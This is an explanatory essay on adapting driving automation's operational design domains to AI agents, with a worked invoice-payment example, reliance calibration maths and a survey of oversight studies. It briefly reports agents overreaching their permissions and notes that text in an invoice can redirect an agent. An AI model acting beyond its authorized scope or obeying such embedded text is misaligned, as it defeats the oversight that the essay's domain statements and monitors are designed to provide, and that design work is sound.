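# Bounding the Operational Design Domain of an AI Agent so That Its Capability Can Be Specified

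## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from driving automation. A manufacturer might design a shuttle to run at low speed around a military base by day, and make no claim about how it would perform on a motorway at night. People who install AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools, need something similar, because how well an agent performs depends on its task, its inputs and its access. It is an open question whether anyone can define an agent's domain tightly enough to quantify its performance there, and then detect when the agent has left it. Most of the vocabulary comes from carmakers, who have worked on their version of the problem for longer.

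### The definition, and one car

The usual definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on weather, geography or time of day, and things the road must have or lack, such as clear lane markings. All of them must hold at once, so a feature built for dry motorways in daylight is outside its ODD on a dry motorway at midnight. SAE International therefore insists that a feature has a single ODD with many variables rather than several ODDs.

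Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) defines where and when the company's driverless taxis can operate in California. The domain covers every type of road that a ride-hailing or delivery vehicle can reach, from freeways to driveways, within an area drawn on a map. It includes all speed limits, day and night, and all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway. The main limits are therefore the mapped area and snow or ice, and speed and time of day no longer restrict the domain.

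Waymo's domain used to be narrower. The driverless testing permit that Waymo (2018) announced covered an area around the company's headquarters, roads with posted limits of up to 65 miles per hour, and fog and light rain. A later permit for commercial service, from the California DMV (Department of Motor Vehicles), covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, again up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and light fog. In November 2025 the department approved an amended domain that, according to Waymo, reaches San Diego and Sacramento and adds a new vehicle model. Each step required an application and an approval, and a car could not widen the domain by driving outside it.

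### What happens at the edge

Conditions change in the middle of a trip, so the designers also have to settle what the car does when it reaches a limit. SAE International's term for this is the fallback, and who performs it depends on the level of automation. (The levels run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the system drives anywhere a typical human driver could and has no ODD limits.)

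At Level 3 the system does all the driving inside its domain but relies on a person being ready to take over. It must detect that it is about to exceed its limits, issue a "request to intervene", and keep driving for at least several seconds while the person resumes control. The person then either continues driving or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable, stopped state. At Level 4 no one has to be ready to take over, so the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and summoning help. Waymo says its system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition outside its operating limits, and that it also alerts the trained driver if one is on board.

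SAE International treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and notes that a system capable of one may be incapable of the other. A thousand good trips inside the domain therefore provide very little evidence about how the car behaves when leaving it.

It is also unclear what counts as a safe stop. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that J3016 in effect lets the minimal risk condition be whatever state the system can manage. Suppose a collision with a deer disables some sensors, and the car stops in a live traffic lane because it can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. That may be the best this system can do, but the essay counts the stop as a system failure because an otherwise sound vehicle on that road could have reached the shoulder. If any stop were acceptable, every system that can stop would meet the requirement,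 and the difference between Levels 3 and 4 would disappear. The essay proposes defining the expected safe state based on the road and the rest of the vehicle, without regard to the automation's limitations.

A related difficulty is who decides that the car has left its domain. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 3 feature whose domain requires visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using its digital map and the car in front. SAE International does not necessarily count this as an exit, because the system itself determines when a change in conditions requires the fallback. ASAM, an association of carmakers and suppliers, takes a different approach in *OpenODD*, its draft language for writing domains in machine-readable form, where every listed attribute should have a binary boundary, in or out, so that software can check it.

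SAE International's leniency is sensible for a car that would otherwise stop operating wherever lane markings are worn. But it lets the system determine when it has left its domain, and an outsider who has only the written domain cannot check that determination. Anyone who wants to attach a success rate to a domain needs something closer to ASAM's version, because each case must be classified as inside or outside the domain before it can be counted.

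### A commitment by the designer

These limits don't physically restrict the car, so a driverless taxi can still drive onto a snowy street even if it wasn't designed for snow. ASAM distinguishes the operational domain, which is the actual conditions, from the operational *design* domain, which is the conditions the designers intend the system to handle. The car has left its ODD when the actual conditions go beyond the intended ones.

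According to the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, no third party can work out a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it, because the domain is part of the product's design and depends on the business model and the appetite for risk as well as on the technology (AVSC, 2020). Testing can show that a car copes with hail, but only the manufacturer can state whether it is meant to drive in hail. California's rules likewise require the manufacturer to identify the ODD in its permit application, while the DMV determines whether the cars may operate, as the state's utilities commission explains in a letter on Waymo's service (CPUC, 2026).

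An ODD is a commitment because it determines which failures count against the manufacturer's claim. If fog is in the domain and the car drives badly in it, that failure counts. If packed snow is outside the domain, driving badly on it doesn't count in the same way, but failing to notice the snow does.

The commitment has two weaknesses. First, it contains no number. SAE International states that its levels express design intent, that manufacturers assign them rather than measure them, and that they imply no judgement about performance. "Designed for fog" doesn't specify how often the car drives correctly in fog. Second, the commitment can be circular, as the minimal risk condition can. A manufacturer could define the domain as "the conditions in which our car drives well", and then no failure could count against the claim. To be useful, the boundary has to use terms that someone can check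 without first looking at whether the system succeeded.

ASAM concedes that no list of attributes can cover everything in the real world, so even a well-drawn boundary will miss things. It therefore asks only for completeness relative to a reference list, which means the designer must place every attribute on that list inside or outside the domain.

### Agents and deployments

There is no standard definition of an AI agent, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) acknowledges before offering its own. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) lists systems that go by the name, among them a pipeline that runs scientific experiments and a set of role-playing models that talk to one another. For a performance claim a narrow sense works best: an AI agent is a language model in a software loop that chooses and carries out actions through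 tools. The model reads its instructions and decides which tool to call and with what arguments. The tool runs, its output goes back into the model's context, and the next choice depends on it. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop, is the harness. (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) splits this software into a harness and a scaffold, but one word will do. It also points out that self-driving cars run an agentic loop of their own, which makes the borrowing from carmakers a little less of a stretch.)

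The same model can perform better or worse depending on what surrounds it. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex draw more capability out of the models inside them. A capability figure therefore has a definite meaning only for a deployment, which is one agent as installed, with its model version, harness, tools, credentials, settings and place of use. Strictly speaking, changing the model or adding a tool creates a new deployment to assess.

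For example, a company might install an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, and either releases the payment or sends the invoice to a clerk.

*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) proposes an "Agentic Job Description" that sets out an agent's jurisdiction, its operating context and the criteria for judging its work. This closely resembles an ODD, though the support for it so far is conceptual analysis of scenarios. Two terms carry over from cars. Domain membership is whether a given case, such as an invoice, lies inside the domain. Domain exit is the moment at which a running agent meets a case, or takes an action, outside the domain. The agent's own actions matter more here than a taxi's would. A car can leave its domain because it starts to snow, but an agent can leave through its next step even while processing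 an ordinary invoice.

Agents also need a fallback for when they cannot or must not continue, either a person who takes over or a tested safe state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents in high-stakes work defer to people when uncertain, and says an agent that abstains or asks for clarification is better than one that is confidently wrong. The invoice agent would defer to the clerk. Halting is not always safe, because if the agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, somebody may well pay the invoice again.

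### Able, permitted, tested

What an agent can do, what its user or owner permits it to do (its authorized scope), and what it has been tested for are three different sets, though people often confuse them. Waymo's filing distinguishes them. The company calls its technology "highly transferable" to new environments, which describes its ability. It still completes a validation process before driverless operation begins in any new area, which is testing, and it requests authorization for the area on the map, which is permission.

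For agents, the sets can differ much more. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* contrasts general-purpose agents with an airline's customer-support agent. General-purpose agents, such as ChatGPT's agent mode, can observe a screen and control the keyboard and mouse. The airline's agent has tools for looking up tickets and issuing refunds, but it has no internet access and cannot run arbitrary code, so it cannot stray far from its job. A general-purpose agent can attempt a large share of what a person at the same computer could, whether or not it is good at the task or anyone wants it done.

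The invoice agent's bank credentials might let it pay any account. The company permits it to pay only approved suppliers, and tested it only on domestic invoices before installing it. If the agent pays an account that is not on the approved list, it exceeds its authorized scope, even if it fills in the transfer correctly. If it pays an approved supplier abroad, the payment is permitted, but nobody has evidence that the agent handles foreign payments correctly. The foreign payment is easier to miss because people can mistake permission for assurance that the agent works. A sound ODD for this agent would include only the kinds of payment that are both permitted and tested. The designer would have to write it down, because neither an access policy nor a test report defines it alone.

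### The claim to be examined

A capability specification is a testable statement of how well a deployment performs, on which tasks and under which conditions. Its basic form is: "deployment X succeeds at rate p or better on cases in domain D, while monitor M is working". In symbols, for a given deployment X,

Pr(success | case in D, M working) ≥ p.

Here M is a runtime monitor, which is software or a person that observes the agent while it works and can raise an alarm or stop it. The rate p is the number missing from SAE International's definition, and someone must be able to decide membership in D without looking at the result.

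The monitor belongs in the claim because people use the number to decide whether to rely on the agent, that is, to act on its output or let it act without checking the result themselves. They can calibrate this reliance, matching it to how well the agent performs, only if they know at the time whether the number applies. In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins asks much the same of autonomous vehicle makers, who should show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

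The claim therefore requires a bounded domain and technically feasible monitoring. If the domain is unbounded, p is a rate over no definite set of cases, and success on the cases someone happened to test can't be used to estimate performance on later ones. Monitoring is needed because the agent can otherwise move to cases that p does not cover while people continue to rely on it as before.

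## Why matching reliance to performance needs a bounded domain

Long before AI agents existed, people relied on machines in conditions the machines could not handle. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to trust machines, describes two ways of getting reliance wrong, which it calls misuse and disuse, following Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse happens when people rely on automation while inadvertently violating the assumptions it depends on. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse happens when people reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

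A clerk who approves a foreign payment without checking it, because the invoice agent handled a hundred domestic ones correctly, is misusing the agent. Another clerk might recheck every routine invoice from a long-standing supplier and lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

### What trust has to match

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Other factors, such as workload, affect whether trust leads to reliance. They apply calibration to trust, which can exceed the automation's capabilities (overtrust) or fall short of them (distrust). Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A clerk who trusts an agent that is right 80% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution.

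Trust can also be more or less specific. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function of a system to a different degree, so the clerk might trust the agent to match invoices to purchase orders but not to convert currencies. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by the situation, so the clerk would take more care on the day a supplier switches to a new invoice format.

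Trust can be matched to performance only if the level of performance is known. To say that the clerk overtrusts the agent, we must be able to state how often the agent is right, which is always a frequency over some set of invoices. Specificity also requires someone to divide the work into parts and establish that the agent performs differently on them. An ODD provides the coarsest useful division, between the cases that a performance claim covers and those it doesn't.

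Lee and See come close to the idea of an ODD. They include the automation's purpose among the kinds of information on which people base their trust, meaning how far people are using it within "the realm of the designers' intent". They observe that operators who know this intent tend to trust the automation to achieve the goals it was designed for. That trust is warranted only if the automation achieves those goals, so people need to know its performance as well as its purpose.

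### When to leave a case unchecked

Dividing the work has a practical payoff when a company decides which payments a clerk should check. Let p be the agent's success rate on cases like the one at hand, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check that catches every error. Leaving the case unchecked costs (1 − p) × L on average, and checking it costs c. The company should therefore leave the case unchecked when

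(1 − p) × L < c.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices. It gets 99% of the 900 ordinary ones right, but only half of the 100 unusual ones, such as those where the supplier has merged two orders. An error costs 200 dollars and a check costs 5 dollars, so an invoice should go unchecked only if the agent's success rate on that kind of invoice is above 97.5%.

The agent makes 9 errors on the ordinary invoices and 50 on the unusual ones, so its overall success rate is 94.1%. If the company applies the rule to this rate, the expected loss on each unchecked invoice is $11.80, so it checks every invoice. If it applies the rule to each kind separately, the expected loss is $2 on an ordinary invoice and $100 on an unusual one, so it checks only the unusual ones.

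| Policy | Cost of checks | Expected loss from errors | Total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 11,800 | 11,800 |
| Check 100 invoices at random | 500 | 10,620 | 11,120 |
| Check everything | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Check only the 100 unusual invoices | 500 | 1,800 | 2,300 |

A random selection of 100 invoices contains only about 6 of the 59 errors, so checking them achieves very little. The saving exists only if a clerk or a program can tell the two kinds of invoice apart before anyone knows whether the payment was right, and sorting mistakes reduce it.

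These figures also show how much the two failures Lee and See describe would cost the company. Checking the 900 ordinary invoices is disuse. The company would spend 4,500 dollars to avoid losses of 1,800, wasting 2,700. Leaving the 100 unusual invoices unchecked is misuse, and it would cost 9,500 dollars more than checking them.

The overall success rate can also lead a company to check too little. If only 30 of the 1,000 invoices were unusual, the rate would be just above 97.5%. A company that looked only at this rate would stop checking altogether, even though the agent would still get half of the unusual invoices wrong.

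Being able to tell good cases from bad can matter more than the average. The theoretical model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) predicts that people can do better with a less accurate assistant if its confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. The decision rule gives the same result. If an agent is right 66% of the time and gives no sign of which cases it got wrong, the company has to check everything, at 5 dollars a case. If another agent is right only 55% of the time but flags every error, the company needs to check just 45% of cases, which comes to 2.25 dollars a case. (The two accuracy levels come from the paper's experiment, in which the less accurate assistant's ratings separated right from wrong almost perfectly.)

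*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves a related result for situations in which each answer comes with a cheap, imperfect score, and the user can accept the answer, reject it or pay for a reliable check. The cheapest policy is to accept answers that score above one threshold, reject those that score below a second, lower threshold, and pay for the check in between. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) similarly concludes that in statistical tests combining cheap AI labels with costly human ones, the practical value of the AI comes from deciding when the cheap information is enough.

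### Whether people rely on AI where it works

The rule describes what a well-informed company should do. Recent experiments suggest that people adjust their reliance in the right direction but too little, and that they find it even harder to adjust case by case.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

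So people did respond to the error rate, but their resolution was poor. The chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to a risk-neutral bidder who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate it had just shown. Caution could explain why the bids were low, but it less easily explains why they changed so little with the error rate. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams also made no significant difference to the bids. But these are averages over all the later diagrams, so they don't show whether people avoided the tool on the kind of diagram it had got wrong, as functional specificity would require.

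*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found a similar sluggishness in an experiment with grammar, travel and visual tasks. People delegated more when they were more confident that the AI would be right. But after seeing new evidence, they revised that confidence only about half as much as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.

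Earlier studies suggest that people also carry their judgements over from one kind of task to another when they shouldn't. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples across 79 tasks of people generalizing from what a model got right or wrong to where else it might succeed. They found that where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the cases people choose for them, because people's expectations don't match the models' strengths. Their example of a more capable model was GPT-4, so the size of the effect may well be out of date. A likely cause of the mismatch is that people reason from human ability. According to the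 survey of earlier work in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people are good at predicting how someone will do on one task from how they did on another, but they are poor at this for language models, onto which they project human notions of difficulty.

Telling people an AI's success rate isn't enough to match their reliance to its performance. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 participants visual reasoning puzzles and told them that the AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. Participants got 37.0% right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. If the historical rate held for these puzzles, they would have done much better by copying the AI's answers. After they saw an explanation of the answer, they became more confident but no more accurate.

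In a second experiment, with 100 participants, Cohen and colleagues chose ten puzzles of which the AI got exactly six right. Participants who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer scored 60.5%, about the same as the 60% they would have scored by always copying the AI. Cohen and colleagues then calculated that a fixed rule would have raised the score to 69.5%. The rule accepted the AI's most probable answer when its probability exceeded that of the second most probable by a wide enough margin, and otherwise kept the participant's own answer. They applied the rule to the same responses after the fact, so nobody has tested it as a policy. But the rule sorts cases without using the right answer, as an ODD boundary should.

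In the third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 participants logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and this time the explanations helped. Participants who read a language model's explanation scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. Showing the probabilities made no significant difference. Presumably a verbal argument is easier to follow and check for flaws than a visual pattern. Even so, participants who read the explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

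If an agent instead says how certain it is, people respond to the wording whether or not the confidence is justified. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied more on strongly worded answers than on weakly or moderately worded ones in every language tested. More detail may not help either, since *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that fine-grained information about uncertainty may increase reliance on the AI.

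### When the check itself fails

The decision rule assumed a check that catches every error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check an agent's finished work. Each of 36 participants completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the automatic tests on two, and passed the tests but contained a defect on the other two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

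Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a single detection rate would describe the human checkers about as poorly as a single success rate describes the agent. More proficient programmers caught more defects, but participants with more experience of AI agents did not.

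Participants' scrutiny also seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. They caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after the failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, and overall participants caught silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one. If the pattern is real, participants' trust was changing with recent events even though the risk in the next task had not fallen.

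*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that the user of an agent must also judge whether it should have taken an action at all. People are unreliable at this too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions shown in permission prompts, depending on the experimental condition. Better displays do not easily solve the problem. The new interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find a computer-use agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

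If a check catches only a fraction d of errors, it is worth paying for only when d × (1 − p) × L exceeds c. Suppose clerks caught about 39% of errors, the rate at which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught silent defects, although nobody has shown that clerks would do this badly with invoices. Checking all 1,000 invoices would then cost about 12,100 dollars, slightly more than checking nothing, while checking only the unusual ones would cost about 8,400. Sorting the invoices would save about 3,400 dollars compared with the best policy without sorting, up from 2,700 with perfect checks, so knowing where the agent fails is worth more when human oversight is weak.

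### Objections to calibration

Software could in principle compare people's trust in a system with its performance as they use it. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that attempts this. It estimates how trustworthy the system is and how far the user trusts it, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and intervenes when the gap is too large. The system's starting value was 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Users' starting trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 0.658. In all 15 sessions, on hiring, finance and law, the chatbot therefore classified the user as trusting the system too little before it had answered any questions. The standard message for that state told users that the system "performs well in general" and that they could rely on it.

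Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting value should come from evidence about the class of task at hand, and that without such evidence the software should leave the user's trust unclassified. The decision rule supports this conclusion because its p is the success rate on cases like the one the clerk is handling, and a general knowledge score doesn't measure that rate for any kind of invoice. If the company used 0.925, it would check every invoice and lose the saving on ordinary ones. The objection is therefore a reason to divide the work instead of calibrating trust to one number for a whole system.

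They also found that a gap between two scores has no fixed meaning. They allowed the smallest gap in the legal scenario and expected the software to intervene most readily there, but it would have intervened least often because the gaps in that scenario happened to be smaller. The decision rule avoids this problem because it expresses the stakes as a loss. If an error cost 2,000 dollars instead of 200, the success rate needed to skip a check would rise from 97.5% to 99.75%. These findings are evidence about the software's design but weak evidence about users in general, because the study had only 15 participants and a hidden observer introduced the faults and scored their severity.

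Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrated trust is often the wrong aim. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker who takes it slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about which path was shorter, but might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

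Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes someone can determine whether an output is correct, the standard for judging it stays stable, and the goals and options are fixed in advance. These conditions hold for "small-world" problems, where people can list the relevant states and consequences, and Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful there. They think people and AI tools should work out together what the decision is about in "large-world" problems, where people can't list the states and consequences.

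The decision rule has the same requirements. Without a standard of correctness there is no p, and the rule allows only the choice of whether to check. Benk and Sokol argue that an earlier account of reliance, also based on decision theory, works only when the decision problem is already settled. The problem is largely settled for paying invoices, because a clerk can compare the payment with the order and the delivery record. It would not be settled if the company asked the agent whether to replace a supplier, since managers could reasonably disagree about the goals and nobody would find out how the alternative would have gone.

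Their objection therefore limits where the rule applies and adds a condition on the domain, which should contain only cases where someone can determine whether the agent succeeded. That condition may not be enough. Benk and Sokol complain that researchers often turn a large-world problem into an artificial small one to suit their methods, and a company could do the same. It might count a payment as correct whenever it matches the purchase order, even if an employee placed the order fraudulently. The company would then lose money despite having a well-bounded domain and an accurate success rate.

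## Writing down the domain of an agent

The company might first define its agent's domain in one sentence: "The agent pays domestic supplier invoices." This names a task and limits it to one country, but it doesn't specify whether the agent may pay an invoice that arrives as a blurred photograph, whether a supplier can insert instructions into the text of an invoice, whether the agent may correct a bank account number before paying, or what happens when the ordering system is down. Any of these could change how often the agent pays correctly, so a success rate for "domestic supplier invoices" would not refer to a definite set of cases.

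A fuller statement has to fix the agent's tasks, inputs, users, data, tools and permitted actions, environment, degree of autonomy, and fallback. For a car, the environment takes up most of the statement. For an agent, the other parts need at least as much care:

- Inputs matter because a language model reads data and instructions in the same form, so a line of text in an invoice can redirect it.
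- Users include the people who can instruct the agent and, in a wider sense, the people its actions affect.
- Data includes whatever the agent remembers from earlier sessions. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organizations that install agents, asks designers to describe this memory because it affects how autonomous the agent is in practice.
- The environment includes the model version and the harness as well as the company's own systems.

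### Finding hazards and drawing a boundary

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the ODD from driving to AI systems in general, using five categories. The application is the field of use, such as health or finance. The users are everyone involved in the system's life cycle, from the people who label the training data to the person typing a request. The vector is the route by which harm can arise or spread, such as a sensor, the training data, the source code or an interface. The last two categories are protected characteristics, which include race, disability and language, and assets, which include money, data and staff.

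These categories become columns in a table of hazards. Assessors work through the combinations and ask what could go wrong in each. In one of Khlaaf's examples, people use a skin cancer classifier on skin tones that were rare in its training data. The application is health, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the likely effect is missed cancers. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, since the same flaw can have different consequences in different settings.

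Filling in the categories can reveal harms that don't show up in a success rate. Suppose the company limits its agent to invoices in English, because it tested no others. Invoices in Spanish then go to a clerk, and the suppliers who send them wait longer to be paid. Every payment may be correct, so p is unaffected, but an assessor who had to fill in the "language" field would probably notice the problem.

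The same categories are much less useful for deciding whether a case is inside the domain. If the entry under application is "finance", a reader can't tell whether the agent may handle an invoice for 12,000 dollars. The categories also don't cover what the system may do, how much it does without a person, or what takes over when it stops. These omissions are understandable for 2023, when Khlaaf's examples of general models included GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, which produce text or images for someone else to use.

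Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, start from the claim that a bank would want to make about an agent. Their working draft, which they circulated in September 2026, describes a document called an Agent Reliability Profile, with a scope written as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

D is the deployment, which is X in the formula for a capability specification. T is the autonomy tier, or how much the agent does on its own. O is the setting: the use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action that the institution permits and prohibits. C is the control envelope, the measures that contain the agent, such as spending caps, restricted credentials, approval steps and logs.

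Hsu and colleagues use the name ODD only for O and call the whole tuple the operating boundary. For a performance claim, though, the whole tuple functions as the ODD, because changing any part of it can affect the success rate. Part of C also overlaps with the runtime monitor M.

### Why one axis is too few

A car's job is always to drive from one place to another, so the safe level of automation depends only on the operating conditions. Hsu and colleagues argue that agents can take a much wider range of actions, so operating conditions alone can't determine how much autonomy is safe. A more autonomous system can also be less dangerous. In one of their comparisons, a fully autonomous agent that can only read files is a lower risk, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click.

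Separate axes are useful because a claim can fail on each of them in a different way, and the evidence of failure is in a different place. An auditor would read the approval logs to find out whether people really approve the agent's actions, and look at the agent's credentials to find out whether it is limited to its permitted actions. In principle, all of this could still go into one long list of conditions, since SAE International already allows a single ODD to have many variables.

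Hsu and colleagues define five autonomy tiers, adapted partly from SAE International's levels. For each tier, they specify who or what provides the fallback. The last column shows what the invoice agent would do at each tier.

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | The invoice agent at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but takes no action | None needed, as a person does the task | Tells the clerk whether an invoice matches its order |
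| T1 | Takes single actions, each at a person's request | The person | Fills in a payment form when the clerk asks |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person | Prepares each payment and waits for approval |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a set trigger occurs | The person, after a handoff | Pays matching invoices and refers the others |
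| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, while software blocks actions outside its limits | A tested safe state, with notice to a person afterwards | Pays within its limits and puts everything else on hold |

A sixth label, U for "unprofiled", covers agents whose limits or fallback nobody has specified. Hsu and colleagues treat this label as a finding the institution has to address.

An agent's tier depends on how people supervise it, not only on how the software is configured. If a clerk is supposed to approve every payment but accepts each one within a second and never edits or rejects any, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3 even though the software is configured for T2. This seems right, given how poorly people checked agents' work in the experiments described earlier. Clerks' behaviour can therefore move a deployment out of its stated domain without any change to the agent.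 A higher tier isn't always riskier, since a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that hands over to someone who has stopped paying attention.

The twelve action classes run roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The first four are reading (A1), analysing (A2), drafting for a person (A3) and recommending (A4). Next come writing to internal records (A5), committing an internal change such as closing a case (A6), contacting outsiders (A7) and making bounded transactions such as blocking a card (A8). The last four are moving funds (A9), filing with a regulator (A10), changing permissions or infrastructure (A11) and delegating to other agents (A12). A11 and A12 rank highest because they can expand what the agent is able to do.

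The classes are useful for comparing agents but too coarse to define the boundary. Changing a supplier's bank details is an internal write, so it falls under A5, which Hsu and colleagues mark as reversible. But if the agent then pays an invoice, the money goes to the new account, and the company may never get it back. Writing a note on the supplier's file is also A5 but does no such damage. A statement therefore has to name operations as well as classes. Hsu and colleagues do this in a worked example of a coding agent, which may open a pull request (a proposed code change) but has no general permission to write.

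Their three worked claims cover the coding agent, an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts and an agent that handles payment exceptions. All three agents are at T2, and none may move money. The scheme can also describe the invoice agent, which releases payments at T3, but that agent has more autonomy than the other three and its action is harder to reverse.

The World Economic Forum proposes a similar document, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, with seven sections, from the agent's identity and scope to sign-offs. It adds a category between permitted and prohibited actions for conditional actions, which need a checkpoint. For the invoice agent, this could include releasing a payment above a certain amount. For every action with serious consequences, the company records why it matters, whether it is reversible, who approves it and where to escalate problems. The Forum emphasizes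 authorization, however, and a company could fill in the permissions correctly without learning how well the agent performs within them.

### The invoice agent's domain, line by line

The company's statement might look like this, with invented limits. The last column shows whether software can check the condition from records available before payment or checking it takes judgement.

| Part | Condition | Check |
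|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The invoice cites exactly one open purchase order | Machine |
| Tasks | The invoice is an ordinary request for payment | Judgement |
| Inputs | The invoice is a PDF in English, sent through the supplier portal | Machine |
| Inputs | The amount is at most 5,000 US dollars, and the currency is US dollars | Machine |
| Inputs | Quantities and prices equal those in the order and the delivery record | Machine |
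| Inputs | The invoice and the order describe the same goods | Judgement |
| Users and others affected | Only accounts staff can instruct the agent | Machine |
| Users and others affected | The supplier is on the approved list and has a US bank account | Machine |
| Users and others affected | The company has no legal dispute with the supplier | Judgement |
| Data | The agent can read orders, delivery records and the supplier file, and keeps no memory between invoices | Machine |
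| Data | The order is genuine, and the goods arrived as recorded | Judgement |
| Permitted actions | Read and compare records, refer an invoice, release one payment for it and record that payment (A1, A2, A4, A5, A9) | Machine |
| Prohibited actions | Everything else, including changing supplier details, contacting suppliers, altering permissions and creating other agents | Machine |
| Environment | The model, harness and tools are the versions that the company tested | Machine |
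| Environment | The ordering, delivery and bank systems are responding | Machine |
| Autonomy | The agent pays without approval, up to 50,000 dollars a day (T3) | Machine |
| Fallback | A clerk is on duty to take referred invoices | Machine |
| Fallback | If a payment goes out but the agent can't record it, software locks the invoice and alerts the clerk | Machine |

Several of the machine-checkable lines address problems described in earlier sections. The line about a single purchase order excludes merged orders, the line about US bank accounts excludes untested foreign payments, and the last line prevents a second payment if the agent stops before recording the first.

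A machine check is only as reliable as the record it reads. If a warehouse worker signs for 40 boxes when only 38 arrived, software will confirm that the quantities match. A fraudulent order can also pass every machine check, so the table has a separate line for whether the goods arrived and the order is genuine.

### Where the boundary blurs

Suppose an approved supplier sends an invoice for 3,000 dollars that matches its order and delivery record exactly. A sentence at the bottom states that payment settles all claims between the two companies. The invoice passes every machine check. One clerk might call it an ordinary request for payment with some boilerplate at the end, while another might call it an offer to settle a dispute and send it to a lawyer.

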